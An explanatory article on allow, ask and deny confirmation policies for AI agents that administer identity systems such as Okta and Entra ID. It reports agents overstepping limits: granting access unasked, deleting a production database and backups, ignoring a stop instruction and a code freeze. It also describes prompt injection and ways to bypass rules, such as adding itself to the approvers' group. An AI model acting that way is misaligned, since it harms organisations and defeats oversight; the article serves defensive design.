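# Allow, ask or deny: human confirmation of AI agents' actions on identity systems

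## What do AI agents do on identity systems, and what do allow, ask and deny mean there?

An identity system consists of the directory, sign-in service and policies in which an organisation records who has an account, how each person proves who they are, and what each may use. Administrators used to run these systems by hand or with scripts. Some now give part of the work to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. The agents create accounts, change group memberships, reset credentials and edit access policies. Human confirmation is a safeguard in which software holds an agent's action, shows it to a person and goes ahead only if the person approves. How much it protects depends on which actions need confirmation and whether the person can tell a harmful request from a routine one.

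### What an identity system holds

The basic record is the account, one for each person or program. Administrators usually put accounts into groups and grant access to the group, so that everyone in "Finance" can open the accounting software. An administrator role gives an account powers over the identity system itself, such as resetting other people's passwords. People prove that an account is theirs with an authenticator, such as a password, an app on a phone, or a passkey, which is a cryptographic key stored on a device and unlocked with a fingerprint or PIN. Sign-in policies set the conditions for signing in, for example that administrators must use a passkey.

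After a person signs in, the system issues a token, a signed piece of data that their software presents to each application in place of a password. Anyone who holds a valid token can get in. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cites an attack in which foreign actors forged tokens with a stolen signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency (Help Net Security, *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, 2026).

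All this is called identity and access management. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) divides the field into identity management, access control and credential management. An agent with administrative access can make changes in all three.

### How an agent acts on it

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes agents as systems that make decisions and act towards complex goals with limited human supervision. An agent takes an instruction, gathers more context, processes the results, perhaps acts, and returns a response. It acts through tool calls, each of which is one request to run a named operation with stated parameters, such as deactivating one user. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for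 connecting agents to other software.

Okta, which sells sign-in and directory services, publishes an open-source MCP server that lets administrators manage their Okta system in ordinary language. An administrator types a command into a program such as Claude Desktop. The model turns the command into a tool call, and the program passes the call to the server. The server signs in to the organisation's Okta system with credentials configured beforehand, checks that it has permission for the operation, and calls Okta's administrative interface. It then returns the result to the model, which puts it into words. The tools cover most of an administrator's daily work: creating, deactivating and deleting users, moving them in and out of groups, managing authentication policies and password rules, and searching the logs.

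One request from an administrator can produce several tool calls. For "Take Dana off everything", the agent might search for Dana's account, list her groups, and then remove her from each group in a separate call. Confirmation therefore works best at the level of the tool call, where the account, the group and the change are all explicit.

Every call must also be made on somebody's authority, which Okta's server can get in two ways. A person can sign in through a browser, and the server then uses the resulting token. Or the server can hold its own cryptographic key and sign in without a person, which Okta recommends for automation.

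Sources disagree on whether an agent should use its user's identity or have its own. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing on which every agent runs under the user's own account and token. The agent has no privilege that the user lacks, and the audit trail records the jobs it submits as the user's. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rejects that arrangement in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026). He argues that when an agent uses a person's login, its actions are indistinguishable from the person's and it can reach everything the person can. He would always give the agent its own identity. When it does a task for one person, each request should also carry that person's identity, so that the agent can do only what both are permitted to do and the logs name both. NIST's *Back to the Future*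 also calls for agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them.

For identity administration, Thakker and NIST have the better case. An administrator's login gives access to everybody's account, while a scientist's gives access only to the scientist's own files and computing jobs. An investigator who finds an unusual grant of access in the log needs to know whether a person or a program made it.

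### Allow, ask and deny

A confirmation policy is a set of rules that assigns each tool call one of three outcomes. Under allow, the call runs at once. Under ask, the call waits until a person, called the approver, approves or refuses it. Under deny, the call does not run, and no approval during the task can change that. The approver may be the person who gave the agent its task or someone else.

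The default settings of *PegasusAI Studio* illustrate allow and ask. An agent may read logs, search documentation, and edit files in the user's own workflow and data folders without asking. It must always ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory or submitting a workflow to run, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. These rules cover files and computing jobs, so a directory of employees would need different ones, but the same pattern applies. The agent can read freely and make changes within a small area, and it must ask before acting outside that area.

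*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives a production example of deny. It lists what human operators, AI agents and conventional workflow engines may do to each class of service. Human operators may change the platform's core once they obtain temporarily elevated rights, and workflow engines may change it too. An AI agent may read there on a user's behalf, but the system denies every write. This deliberately gives the agent less power than the person it works for, which is a common recommendation. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges or roles.

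A designer can also split one operation into parts with different outcomes. Thakker's infrastructure agent may freely draft a change and run the plan for it, but applying the change requires the same review as a human's change. An equivalent agent on an identity system would be allowed to prepare a new sign-in policy but not to switch it on.

### Confirmation, authentication and authorization

People often run three separate checks together, because all of them can end with someone pressing a button marked "Approve".

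Authentication, as NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) describes it, establishes that a claimant is a subscriber whom the system already knows. Standing authorization determines what an account may do in general, such as reset passwords or only read logs. Confirmation determines whether one particular action may run now. The phone prompt "Are you trying to sign in?" looks like a confirmation but is part of authentication.

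Suppose a help-desk worker has signed in with a passkey, and both her account and the agent's are authorized to reset passwords. The agent proposes to reset the finance director's password. Authentication and authorization have both succeeded, but the reset could still be a mistake if the person who phoned was not the finance director. Only the confirmation is about that particular reset at that moment. Her approval cannot give the agent's account a permission it lacks. Confirmation only restricts what the account is already authorized to do, so the wider that standing authorization is, the more depends on each answer.

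In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* (November 2026), Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for businesses, gave a first-hand account of an agent that exceeded these limits. His team was testing an assistant meant to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. Instead of filing a request, the agent almost immediately called the permission endpoint, the address where the application accepts changes to who can see what. Nobody had told it to grant access or tried to attack it.

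This is overreach, an action beyond the agent's task. Vuppala does not name the product or the model, or report whether the attempt succeeded. One anecdote cannot show how often agents overreach, but it does show that ordinary urgency in a conversation can be enough to cause it, without any hostile instruction.

Vuppala then repeats the scenario with a hypothetical employee, Emily, who has signed in and confirmed a request for viewing access. She adds that the owner is away and asks the agent to just give her access. Her sign-in is valid and her confirmation is genuine, but the confirmation covers only the filing of one request, and nobody with authority over the dashboard has approved anything. In the design he recommends, the application refuses the agent's call because the agent's connection can only check access. A separate service makes the changes, using a credential that the agent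 never sees.

The test incident also exposes a weakness in ask rules. A rule attached only to the request-filing tool would not have been triggered, because the agent bypassed that tool. The ask rule must cover every route to the same change, or the receiving system must refuse the routes the rule doesn't cover. NIST's ten design tenets for agent identity similarly separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026).

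### Why identity actions are a special case

Agents can do damage in any system they can write to. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software firm, that was meant to be doing routine work in a test environment. While trying to fix a mismatched credential, the agent deleted the production database and its backups with a single call to the hosting provider, Railway. Railway delayed such deletions by 48 hours when people made them on its dashboard, but carried them out at once when they came through its programming interface. It recovered the data and has since applied the delay to both routes.

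Agents work through programming interfaces, so a warning or delay that exists only on an administrator's screen does not slow them down. This applies to identity systems as it did in the PocketOS incident, although that was not strictly an identity failure. In other respects, identity actions differ from deleting a database.

An identity action changes what people and programs can do afterwards. When an agent adds someone to a group, nothing visibly breaks, and the new access usually lasts long after the task is over. Removing the membership ends the access but does not recover any documents the person copied in the meantime. A token issued before a correction may also keep working until it expires or someone revokes it. Vuppala points out that if the agent acted through a shared administrator account, the grant looks legitimate in the log and nothing records who wanted it.

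Some identity actions can lock everyone out. For example, a policy requiring all staff to sign in with passkeys would do this if it took effect a week before they received any. Administrators couldn't reverse the change because they would also need a passkey to sign in. Careful organisations therefore keep an emergency account that is exempt from the normal rules, but an agent that can edit sign-in policies may also be able to remove the exemption.

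The most awkward property of identity actions is that they can change the powers of the agent, or of the person who is supposed to check it. In *PegasusAI Studio*, a write outside the project folders always requires confirmation because it could change the agent's own permission settings. On an identity system, changing permissions is routine. Suppose approval requests go to the members of a group called "IT Approvals", and the confirmation policy lets the agent add people to groups without asking. The agent can then add its own account, or one that an intruder controls, to "IT Approvals". Every ask rule remains in place, but the next request goes to the wrong party. It therefore helps to have a separate term, privileged action, for anything that grants, widens or protects administrative power.

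### A help-desk agent with eight actions

In one example, employees write to an AI agent when they change phones, join a new team, leave the company or cannot sign in. The agent has its own account on the identity system and can take eight actions.

| Action | What changes at once | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Read sign-in logs | Nothing | The agent learns who signs in, when and from where |
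| Reset a password | The old password stops working | Whoever receives the new one may be able to sign in as the user |
| Remove an authenticator | A phone or passkey no longer counts as proof | The account rests on weaker proof, or someone enrols a new device |
| Add a user to an ordinary group | The user gains the group's applications and files | Access outlasts the reason for it |
| Add a user to an administrator role | The user gains power over other accounts | The user can make further grants |
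| Deactivate an account | The user can no longer sign in | Work stops until someone reactivates the account |
| Delete an account | The account and its memberships disappear | Recovery depends on the product and on how soon someone notices |
| Edit a sign-in policy | The conditions of entry change for everyone the policy covers | Intruders get in more easily, or staff cannot get in at all |

The name of an action is not enough to sort it into allow, ask or deny. Resetting an intern's password and resetting the password of the person who approves the agent's requests are the same operation with a different parameter. The sequence of actions also matters. An agent could read the logs, find an administrator who has not signed in for months, reset that administrator's password and remove their authenticator. Resetting a password and removing an authenticator are ordinary steps in account recovery,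 which NIST's *Glossary* defines as regaining ownership of an account and its associated information and privileges. If the agent carries out these steps for the wrong person, that person gains an administrator's powers even though the agent never used the action that grants an administrator role.

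## How should a policy decide which actions run, wait or are refused?

Suppose an employee tells the help-desk agent that she has joined the finance team and needs its files. The agent proposes a tool call that would add her account to the group "Finance-Read". Before the call reaches the identity system, software has to compare it with the confirmation policy and choose allow, ask or deny.

### One tool call, step by step

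Each rule pairs a condition, such as "the tool adds a user to a group", with an outcome. The software first collects every rule that matches the call, and there may be several. For example, an organisation might allow all group changes but ask about changes to "IT Approvals", the group whose members answer the agent's requests. A call that adds someone to that group matches both rules.

When several rules match an action, the safest policy is to apply the most restrictive one, so that deny overrides ask and ask overrides allow. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific. An organisation can add its own check, called a hook, which can refuse a call but cannot override the deny and ask rules by approving one. Codex, the coding agent described in OpenAI's *Rules*, also applies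 the strictest match. It splits a simple chain of shell commands and checks each command separately, so a destructive command is not allowed just because it is chained to a harmless one. Each change likewise needs its own check when an identity tool accepts a list of changes in one call.

Other products resolve conflicts differently. According to Docker's *Permissions*, Docker's agent software checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules. In that order, the broad allow rule for group changes would override the ask rule for "IT Approvals", and the agent could add its own account without asking anyone. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) recommends a similar order as a general pattern, in which people are asked only about actions that no deny or allow rule covers. In Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, every rule has a priority number,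 and the matching rule with the highest number applies (Google, *Policy engine*). Administrators' rules always outrank users' rules, which gives a company central control but also lets an administrator's careless allow rule override a user's deny rule.

Strictest-wins also has a drawback, since exceptions can only tighten a rule. A designer cannot write "ask about every group except these five" as one broad ask rule and five narrow allow rules, because the ask rule would override them. The designer has to write only the five allow rules and let the default apply to every other group.

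A policy's default is the outcome when no rule matches. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a policy engine for agents that uses an open-source policy language called Cedar. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a call is allowed only if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does, so a call that matches no rule is denied. Cedar can only allow or deny, so an organisation must build the ask step separately. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools, that asks the user when no rule matches. Docker offers four modes for unmatched calls. It can ask about all of them, run those it considers safe and ask about the rest, run those it considers safe and refuse the rest, or run all of them.

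A policy for an identity system should not allow actions that no rule covers. Agents discover tools while they run, so a vendor could add a "merge accounts" tool to its MCP server overnight and an agent could use it the next morning, before anyone had written a rule for it.

Ask rules also need a default for when nobody answers. Gemini CLI treats ask as deny when it runs without a person present. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to another reviewer or the software blocks the action.

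### Why a sentence in the prompt is not enforcement

If a designer relied only on a line in the agent's instructions, such as "Ask before you change an administrator's account," the model would probably comply most of the time, but nothing would stop the call when it didn't.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a language model does not reliably separate commands from data, so text planted in a help-desk ticket can redirect it, an attack called prompt injection. The model can also make mistakes. The check therefore belongs in or after the program that runs the tools, where the model's reasoning does not affect the result.

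In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agent systems and found that 14 let users specify policies. When users write those policies in natural language, enforcement depends on the same model the policies are supposed to restrain. Wang and colleagues compare this to accepting the agent's promise to behave.

Two incidents show that such a promise can fail. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. UT Austin's lecture *Authorization you build* describes a July 2025 incident on the coding platform Replit, in which an agent changed the live database even though its user had repeatedly declared a code freeze. The agent erased records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The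 freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's credentials allowed it to change the live system.

Software enforcement can also hide tools from the model. Claude Code hides a tool when a deny rule covers all of it, and AWS's gateway doesn't list tools that the policy would always deny. If the help-desk agent never sees a tool for assigning administrator roles, an attacker will find it harder to talk the agent into using one. The deny rule still applies if the model guesses the tool's name.

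How much the rules cover depends on where the software that enforces them runs. Docker enforces its permissions on the user's side and warns against treating them as a security boundary for untrusted agents. Such rules apply to tool calls, so they miss a program that calls an outside service directly, as the UT Austin lecture points out. AWS instead places a gateway between the agent and its tools. Its policy feature, announced in March in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), lets a security team update the rules without changing the agent's code. But the gateway covers only the traffic that passes through it, and an agent that also holds an administrator's token can bypass it. This is another reason to keep the working credential from the agent, as Vuppala recommends.

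### What a rule can refer to

The simplest rules apply to a named tool, for example allowing "list users" and denying "delete user". They work well when each tool does one thing. On Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, the right to reset a password includes the right to change the user's phone numbers and alternative email addresses, because, according to Microsoft, self-service password reset depends on them. If a policy requires confirmation for "reset password" but allows a general "update user" tool, the agent could replace the finance director's mobile number without confirmation, and whoever held the new phone might then reset the password.

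Docker and Google also support rules based on annotations, which are labels such as "read-only" that a tool's maker attaches to the tool. These rules save work, but the policy then relies on the maker's description.

Rules that check a call's parameters can cover some cases that rules based on tool names miss. AWS's standard example permits refunds only below $500. On an identity system, the useful parameters are the group, the role and the property that will change. AWS separates information in the caller's signed token, which the model cannot alter, from the parameters of the call, which the model writes. A rule can restrict a parameter's value but cannot ensure that the value is true. If a policy allowed every password reset with the reason "verified by phone", the model could get a reset allowed by entering that reason, even if it were false.

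Claude Code's parameter rules can only deny a call or ask about it, because one safe value does not make the whole call safe. They match only top-level parameters and never match a parameter that the model leaves out. For MCP tools, including those on Okta's server, Claude Code ignores parameter rules in its settings files and accepts only deny rules given when the program starts. An administrator who wanted to ask about additions to "IT Approvals" and no other group would therefore need a hook or a gateway.

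Rules that match the text of shell commands are even weaker. In Anthropic's example, a rule is meant to limit the download program curl to one website, but an agent can bypass it by putting an option before the address, using a different protocol or storing the address in a variable. An agent that manages the directory through a fixed set of tools is easier to govern than one that runs shell commands.

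For many identity actions, the target matters most. Entra ID already has detailed rules on which administrators may reset whose passwords. A help-desk administrator can reset them for ordinary users and holders of some minor roles, but not for a Global Administrator, the most powerful role. Microsoft is equally strict about people who hold no administrator role but belong to a group that can be assigned one. Only two of the six roles in its table can reset their passwords. An organisation could copy these rules into its agent's policy, but it would also have to protect the accounts of the people who approve the agent's actions.

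A typical call contains only an account identifier, so the policy software has to check the directory at the time of the call to find out whether the account belongs to an administrator. If the model supplied that information instead, the policy would rely on another parameter written by the model rather than on the directory's record.

Rules based on the number of affected accounts predate AI agents. If more than 500 deletions are pending when Entra ID copies changes from a company's own directory, it stops the whole transfer before deleting anything, and Microsoft emails a warning. By default, Okta lets an import remove at most 20% of an application's users, according to its *Enable or disable import safeguards*. Above that limit, Okta's *Resolve import safeguard warnings on the Import Monitoring dashboard* says an administrator chooses whether to resume or cancel the import, so the safeguard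 is an ask rule triggered by volume.

Both defaults are loose for an agent. A firm with 300 employees would never reach 500 deletions, and 20% of 10,000 users is 2,000 people. An agent may also deactivate accounts one call at a time, so that no single call looks large. Cedar evaluates each request separately and stores no record of earlier ones, so another component has to count the deactivations and supply the total with each request.

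### Rules over plain-language consequences

People find it easier to state a preference about consequences than about tools. "Ask me before you delete anything" covers hundreds of operations, including ones that do not exist yet. To enforce it, software must know which tools delete things, and Yan tested whether a language model can work that out. (In the accompanying user study, participants set most of their own rules to "ask".)

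When the agent first discovers a tool, Yan's model reads the tool's name, description and list of inputs. It then labels what the tool can do (such as read, modify, delete, spend, or handle credentials and identity), how sensitive the data is, and whether the effects reach other people. To measure accuracy, Yan drew 120 tools from a collection of 538, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones, and had three people label each tool independently. Yan used 20 tools to refine the model's instructions and tested it on the other 100.

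On those unseen tools, the model's action labels matched the human labels exactly in 69.0% of cases. Agreement on the main action, ignoring secondary labels, was 90.0%. Simpler methods did worse. On the full set of 120, matching keywords such as "delete" gave 43.3% exact agreement, against 72.5% for the model.

The stricter figure is the relevant one for identity tools. An "update user" tool mainly modifies a record, but it can also change a recovery phone number. The main-action score does not penalize a model for missing this secondary action.

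Yan then simulated a rule that blocks a whole category of tools. With the model's labels, the rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to a person lowered the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The improvement was small because only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. When Yan repeated the classification on ten difficult tools, five received different action labels, but not all of those five had low confidence.

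Yan obtained these results with honest tool descriptions and did not test tools with misleading names or hidden instructions. Yan concludes that the mapper is not reliable enough to act as a security boundary on its own. The mapper also classifies tools rather than individual calls, so it cannot distinguish resetting an intern's password from resetting an administrator's. AWS similarly recommends in its guidance on human approval that fixed logic decide the level of risk, though a model may make a suggestion for that logic to check.

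A help-desk agent with eight actions does not need a mapper to label them, because an administrator can do it in an afternoon. Automatic labelling becomes attractive when an agent connects to dozens of servers, but a person should still review the labels for anything that touches credentials or roles.

### Reversibility, impact and privilege gain

Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if they were wrong. They warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain. The UT Austin lecture uses similar criteria. Reads run automatically, reversible changes to something shared require a notification, actions with outside consequences require approval of the exact action, and destroying data requires two people or an emergency procedure.

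On identity systems, an edit can be harder to undo than a deletion. Administrators can restore a deleted Entra ID user within 30 days, according to Microsoft's *Recoverability best practices*. Microsoft's *Recover from deletions* adds that the account returns with its group memberships, roles, licences and application assignments. Editing a sign-in policy overwrites the old settings, which can't be restored from a recycle bin, so administrators have to rebuild the policy from a copy, if they kept one. Microsoft recommends extra sign-in requirements for permanent deletions and for changes to these policies.

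An action's impact depends on connections that the tool call does not show. For example, if a company grants access to its accounting software through a group, deleting the group removes every member's access.

These two criteria misclassify the most dangerous identity actions. An agent can add someone to an administrator role with one call and remove them with another, so by reversibility the grant belongs with the shared changes that need only a notification. But if the agent makes an intruder an administrator at 10:00 and a colleague notices at 10:10, the intruder has had ten minutes to create a second administrator account and register a passkey on someone else's account, and removing the original role reverses neither change.

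Designers should ask separately whether an action gives anyone, including the agent, more power over accounts, credentials or policies. Such a gain in privilege could be counted as high impact, but a designer who estimates impact from an action's direct damage will miss it, because the harm from granting a role comes from the later actions it makes possible.

Microsoft Entra ID's "privileged" label can help a policy decide which actions run, wait or are refused. Entra ID gives a permission this label if its holder can use it to delegate administration, modify credentials, change authentication or authorization policies, or access restricted data. At least four of the help-desk agent's actions meet that definition: resetting a password, removing an authenticator, assigning an administrator role and editing a sign-in policy. The label applies to the permission regardless of the target, so a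 policy still needs to check whose password the agent would reset.

Microsoft also advises organisations to protect any system that can manage privileged roles as strictly as the roles themselves. That applies to the agent and to the place where its confirmation policy is stored. Gemini CLI, for example, ignores administrators' policy files in the standard location if ordinary users can change them.

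### When asking pays

The criteria rank actions by danger but do not show where the boundaries between allow, ask and deny should lie. A simple calculation of expected value does. Let p be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong action runs, and V the value of a right action that runs. Asking costs c, in the approver's time and in delay. The approver refuses a share h of wrong actions, which is the catch rate, and mistakenly refuses a share f of right ones. The expected values are then:

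- Allow: (1 − p)·V − p·L
- Ask: (1 − p)(1 − f)·V − p(1 − h)·L − c
- Deny: 0

Subtracting the value of allowing from the value of asking shows that asking is better than allowing when

p·h·L > c + (1 − p)·f·V.

The left side is the loss that the approver prevents. The right side is the cost of the question plus the value of good actions that the approver stops by mistake. Asking is better than denying when

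(1 − p)(1 − f)·V > p(1 − h)·L + c.

The left side is the useful work that gets through, and the right side is the harm that gets through plus the burden of asking for confirmation.

Asking can be the best of the three options only if h is greater than f, meaning that the approver refuses wrong actions more often than right ones. An approver who accepts everything has h = 0, so asking takes time and prevents nothing. Asking someone who refuses right and wrong actions equally often also takes time and adds no information. In either case, the organisation should allow the action if it is worth more than it risks, and deny it otherwise.

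The inequalities also show why a policy needs deny rules even when an approver is always available. If p is fixed and the approver is imperfect, asking becomes better than allowing as L rises. If L rises further, the expected harm from actions the approver wrongly approves outweighs the value of the useful work, and denying becomes best. A low V also favours denying. If a human administrator can make a rare change in two minutes, the organisation gains little by letting the agent make it.

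The calculation assumes that a denial has zero value, so V must mean the benefit over the alternative, usually a person doing the job. It also uses average losses, although an organisation may reasonably accept a higher average loss to avoid a small chance of losing control of its whole directory. Finally, it judges each action separately, so it misses harmful sequences of individually plausible steps.

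The most doubtful assumption is that p, h and c stay fixed. An attacker who learns that the agent may add users to certain groups without asking will target those groups, which raises p where the policy is most relaxed. Each additional request can also reduce the attention that the approver gives to the others, so a new ask rule that looks worthwhile on its own may still make the whole policy worse.

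### The eight help-desk actions, sorted

The table applies these criteria to the help-desk agent. The outcomes are judgements for an ordinary company. A company with stronger recovery tools or better-informed approvers could reasonably choose different outcomes for some actions.

| Action | Outcome | Reason | What changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read sign-in logs | Allow | Reading changes nothing, and the agent does it constantly | Ask before a bulk export or a search for one person's whereabouts |
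| Reset a password | Ask | A mistaken reset can hand over the account | Deny for administrators and approvers |
| Remove an authenticator | Ask | The account then rests on weaker proof | Deny for administrators and approvers; require a second approver if the agent has just reset the same user's password |
| Add a user to an ordinary group | Allow for groups on a reviewed list, otherwise ask | Removal is easy, but unneeded access tends to stay | Deny if the group carries an administrator role or its members approve the agent's requests; ask once daily additions pass a limit |
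| Add a user to an administrator role | Deny | The new powers work at once, and a person can make these rare grants | Ask a senior administrator if the grant expires automatically within hours |
| Deactivate an account | Ask | Reactivation is easy, but a mistake stops someone's work | Allow if personnel records show that the user has left; deny for emergency accounts |
| Delete an account | Ask | Some products can restore it for a limited time | Deny permanent deletion, and any deletion where the product offers no way back |
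| Edit a sign-in policy | Deny | A mistake affects everyone the policy covers, and the edit overwrites the old settings | Allow drafting; ask if the change applies only to a test group |

In its baseline, AWS recommends a reviewer even for low-risk changes, so a policy that allows additions to listed groups without review is less strict. This makes sense only if someone keeps the list short and checks what each group gives access to.

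Whether deactivating an account should wait for approval depends heavily on the harm a delay would cause. If the security team has good evidence that an intruder is using an account, each minute spent waiting adds to the damage. An organisation might then let the agent deactivate the account immediately and have a person review the decision afterwards. But an attacker who could fake the evidence could use this rule to lock people out, so the policy still denies deactivation of the emergency account.

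The rows also need different kinds of rules. Under strictest-wins, "ask, but deny for administrators" can be written as an ask rule and a deny rule, because the deny rule overrides the ask rule. "Ask, but allow if the user has left" needs a narrow allow rule and a default of ask, because an explicit ask rule would override the allow rule. Some systems also let approvers choose "don't ask again", as Claude Code does for some actions. That choice saves an allow rule, which can stop later prompts that come from the default but not those that come from an explicit ask rule. Password resets should therefore have an explicit ask rule. AWS advises tying standing approvals to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and excluding high-risk actions or requiring fresh confirmation at intervals.

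It is easy to make a mistake in a rule without noticing. Codex lets an author attach examples of commands that a rule should and should not match, and it checks them when it loads the rule. AWS's analysis tool compares two versions of a policy and reports whether the new one permits more. In one of AWS's examples, a policy refused bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and an editor added a condition so that the refusal applied only to orders above 200 units. The new rule allowed an order of 73 units that the old one would have blocked, even though the added condition made it look stricter. Similarly, on an identity system, changing "deny password resets for administrators" to "deny password resets for administrators outside office hours" would let the agent reset those passwords during office hours.

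## What do identity products ask a person to confirm?

Vendors of commercial identity products set part of their customers' confirmation policy by deciding which agent actions need a person's approval. Okta and Microsoft made very different choices. Okta's open-source server asks the administrator before it deletes or deactivates something. Microsoft's agent for sign-in policies prepares changes that affect nobody until an administrator accepts them.

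### How Okta's open-source server asks

Okta released its open-source MCP server for general use in February 2026 and added confirmation a month later. In its release notes, Okta (2026) gives deleting applications and deactivating users as examples of operations that now need explicit confirmation. The server requests confirmation through elicitation, the MCP feature that lets a server request input from the user during a tool call.

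Suppose an administrator types "Dana has left, close her account" into Claude Desktop. Claude Desktop is the client, the program that connects the model to the server. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* specification, the exchange runs like this:

1. When the client connects to the server, it declares that it supports elicitation.
2. The model calls the tool that deactivates a user, with Dana's account identifier as the parameter.
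3. The server holds the call and sends the client a message for the person, along with a description of the form to display.
4. The client displays the form. It must make clear which server is asking and offer ways to decline or cancel.
5. The client returns "accept" with the contents of the form, "decline" if the person refused, or "cancel" if the person closed the window without choosing.
6. The server completes or abandons the call and returns the result to the model.

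Okta's form has a yes/no field named "confirm". According to Okta's (2026) tests for its user tools, the server deactivates the account only if the person accepts the form and the field is set to yes. Any other answer cancels the operation.

The question and the answer pass between the server and the client, not through the model, so text planted in a help-desk ticket may lead the model to propose a deactivation but can't make it approve one. This makes elicitation much stronger than an instruction in the prompt. It still depends on the client, because the server receives only the word "accept" and can't check that a person saw the form. The standard also lets a server supply default values, which clients should fill in beforehand. If a server set "confirm" to yes by default, a person could approve the action with one careless click.

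The approver is whoever is using the client, normally the administrator who gave the agent its task. That person can notice that the agent has picked the wrong Dana. But the prompt does little to stop an administrator who is mistaken about who has left, or an intruder who has taken over the administrator's computer.

### When the client cannot show the question

Not every client supports elicitation. A compatibility list in django-stateless-mcp's *elicitation forms and confirmations*, checked on 10 August 2026, shows that Cursor and GitHub Copilot for VS Code support it, while Gemini CLI returns an error. The server therefore needs a fallback for when it cannot ask anyone. It can block the action, which is called failing closed, or run it anyway, which is called failing open.

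Okta's documentation of this fallback doesn't match its code. According to the release notes, the server returns a JSON payload (a block of structured text) and the model handles the confirmation. In late November 2026, Okta's setup guide still had the same arrangement, in which the payload describes the pending action so that the model can relay the request to the user. Even as documented, this is weaker than elicitation, because the model relays both the question and the user's answer.

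The February 2026 tests for the user tools require the server to deactivate a user, and even to permanently delete a deactivated user, without any confirmation if the client lacks elicitation. They require the same if the client supports elicitation but the prompt produces an error. According to a comment in the file, the developers kept the old behaviour for clients that could not show the new prompt because the server had never had a separate confirmation tool for users.

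In its tests for those tools, Okta (2026) expects the server to deactivate an application without confirmation when elicitation is missing. For a deletion, the server instead returns a payload that directs the model to a second tool, which deletes the application if the call includes the word "DELETE". The model can supply that word itself, so the protection depends on the model checking with a person first. Even so, deleting an application had more protection than permanently deleting an employee's account.

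The code these tools all share was safer than the way some of them used it. Okta's tests of this code (2026) show that it fails closed by default, withholding confirmation and returning the payload. It fails open only if a developer turns on the option "auto_confirm_on_fallback".

It is unclear whether the current server still deactivates users without confirmation. The tests date from just before the March release, and Okta may have changed the code since. By June, Okta had promised in the repository's README, which describes the server's tools, that the server would return the payload for users as well. But the release notes up to October record no change to the fallback, and the README lists leftover confirmation tools only for groups and applications. Nor does the README explain which tool the model should call if the server returns a payload for a user and the person agrees. An administrator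 can check the server's behavior in a few minutes by connecting a client without elicitation to a test directory and asking it to deactivate a dummy account.

The difference matters most for agents that run unattended. With the key-based sign-in that Okta recommends for automation, there may be no person at the client, so the result depends on which client the organisation chose. When an administrator sets Codex never to ask for approval, it declines every elicitation automatically, according to *MCP Elicitations in Codex CLI* (2026). Okta's server treats that as a refusal and does not deactivate the account. With a client that lacks elicitation, the February code would have deactivated the same account unless the client's own rules stopped the call.

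A gateway between the client and the server can also keep the prompt from reaching the person. AWS's gateway lets a server use elicitation, which is a request for user input, only if the client has declared support for it. Otherwise the gateway returns an error. AWS advises developers to write a fallback, such as using default values or skipping the operation. Default values suit a form that collects an address, but skipping the operation is the safe choice for a confirmation, because a default of yes would let the action proceed without a person's approval.

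The server should refuse to permanently delete a former employee's account if it cannot ask a person to confirm, because the deletion is not urgent, unlike disabling an account that an intruder is using.

### What a destructiveness trigger leaves out

Even when the prompt works, it covers only part of what the agent can do. The README marks each tool that "prompts for confirmation". These include most tools that delete something or switch it off, but none that create something, change it or switch it on.

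| Marked as prompting | Not marked |
|---|---|
| Deactivate or delete a user | Create a user, or change a user's phone number |
| Delete a group | Add a user to a group, or remove one |
| Deactivate or delete a sign-in policy or one of its rules | Create, edit or activate a policy or rule |
| Delete the customised sign-in page | Replace the live sign-in page |
| Deactivate or delete an application | Create, edit or activate an application |

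According to this listing, neither adding a user to a group nor removing one prompts anyone for confirmation, even if the group is privileged. One of Okta's sample requests for the removal tool is "Revoke Jane's admin privileges", so Okta expects some groups to carry administrative power. An agent could grant that power by adding someone to such a group.

The server asks a person to confirm before an agent deactivates a sign-in policy. One sample request for deactivation is "Temporarily disable MFA for testing", where MFA means multifactor authentication, the requirement for a second proof at sign-in. But the agent could get much the same result without a prompt by editing the policy or adding a rule that exempts certain people, because neither of those tools is marked as needing confirmation. Okta's sample requests for new rules include an exception for executives.

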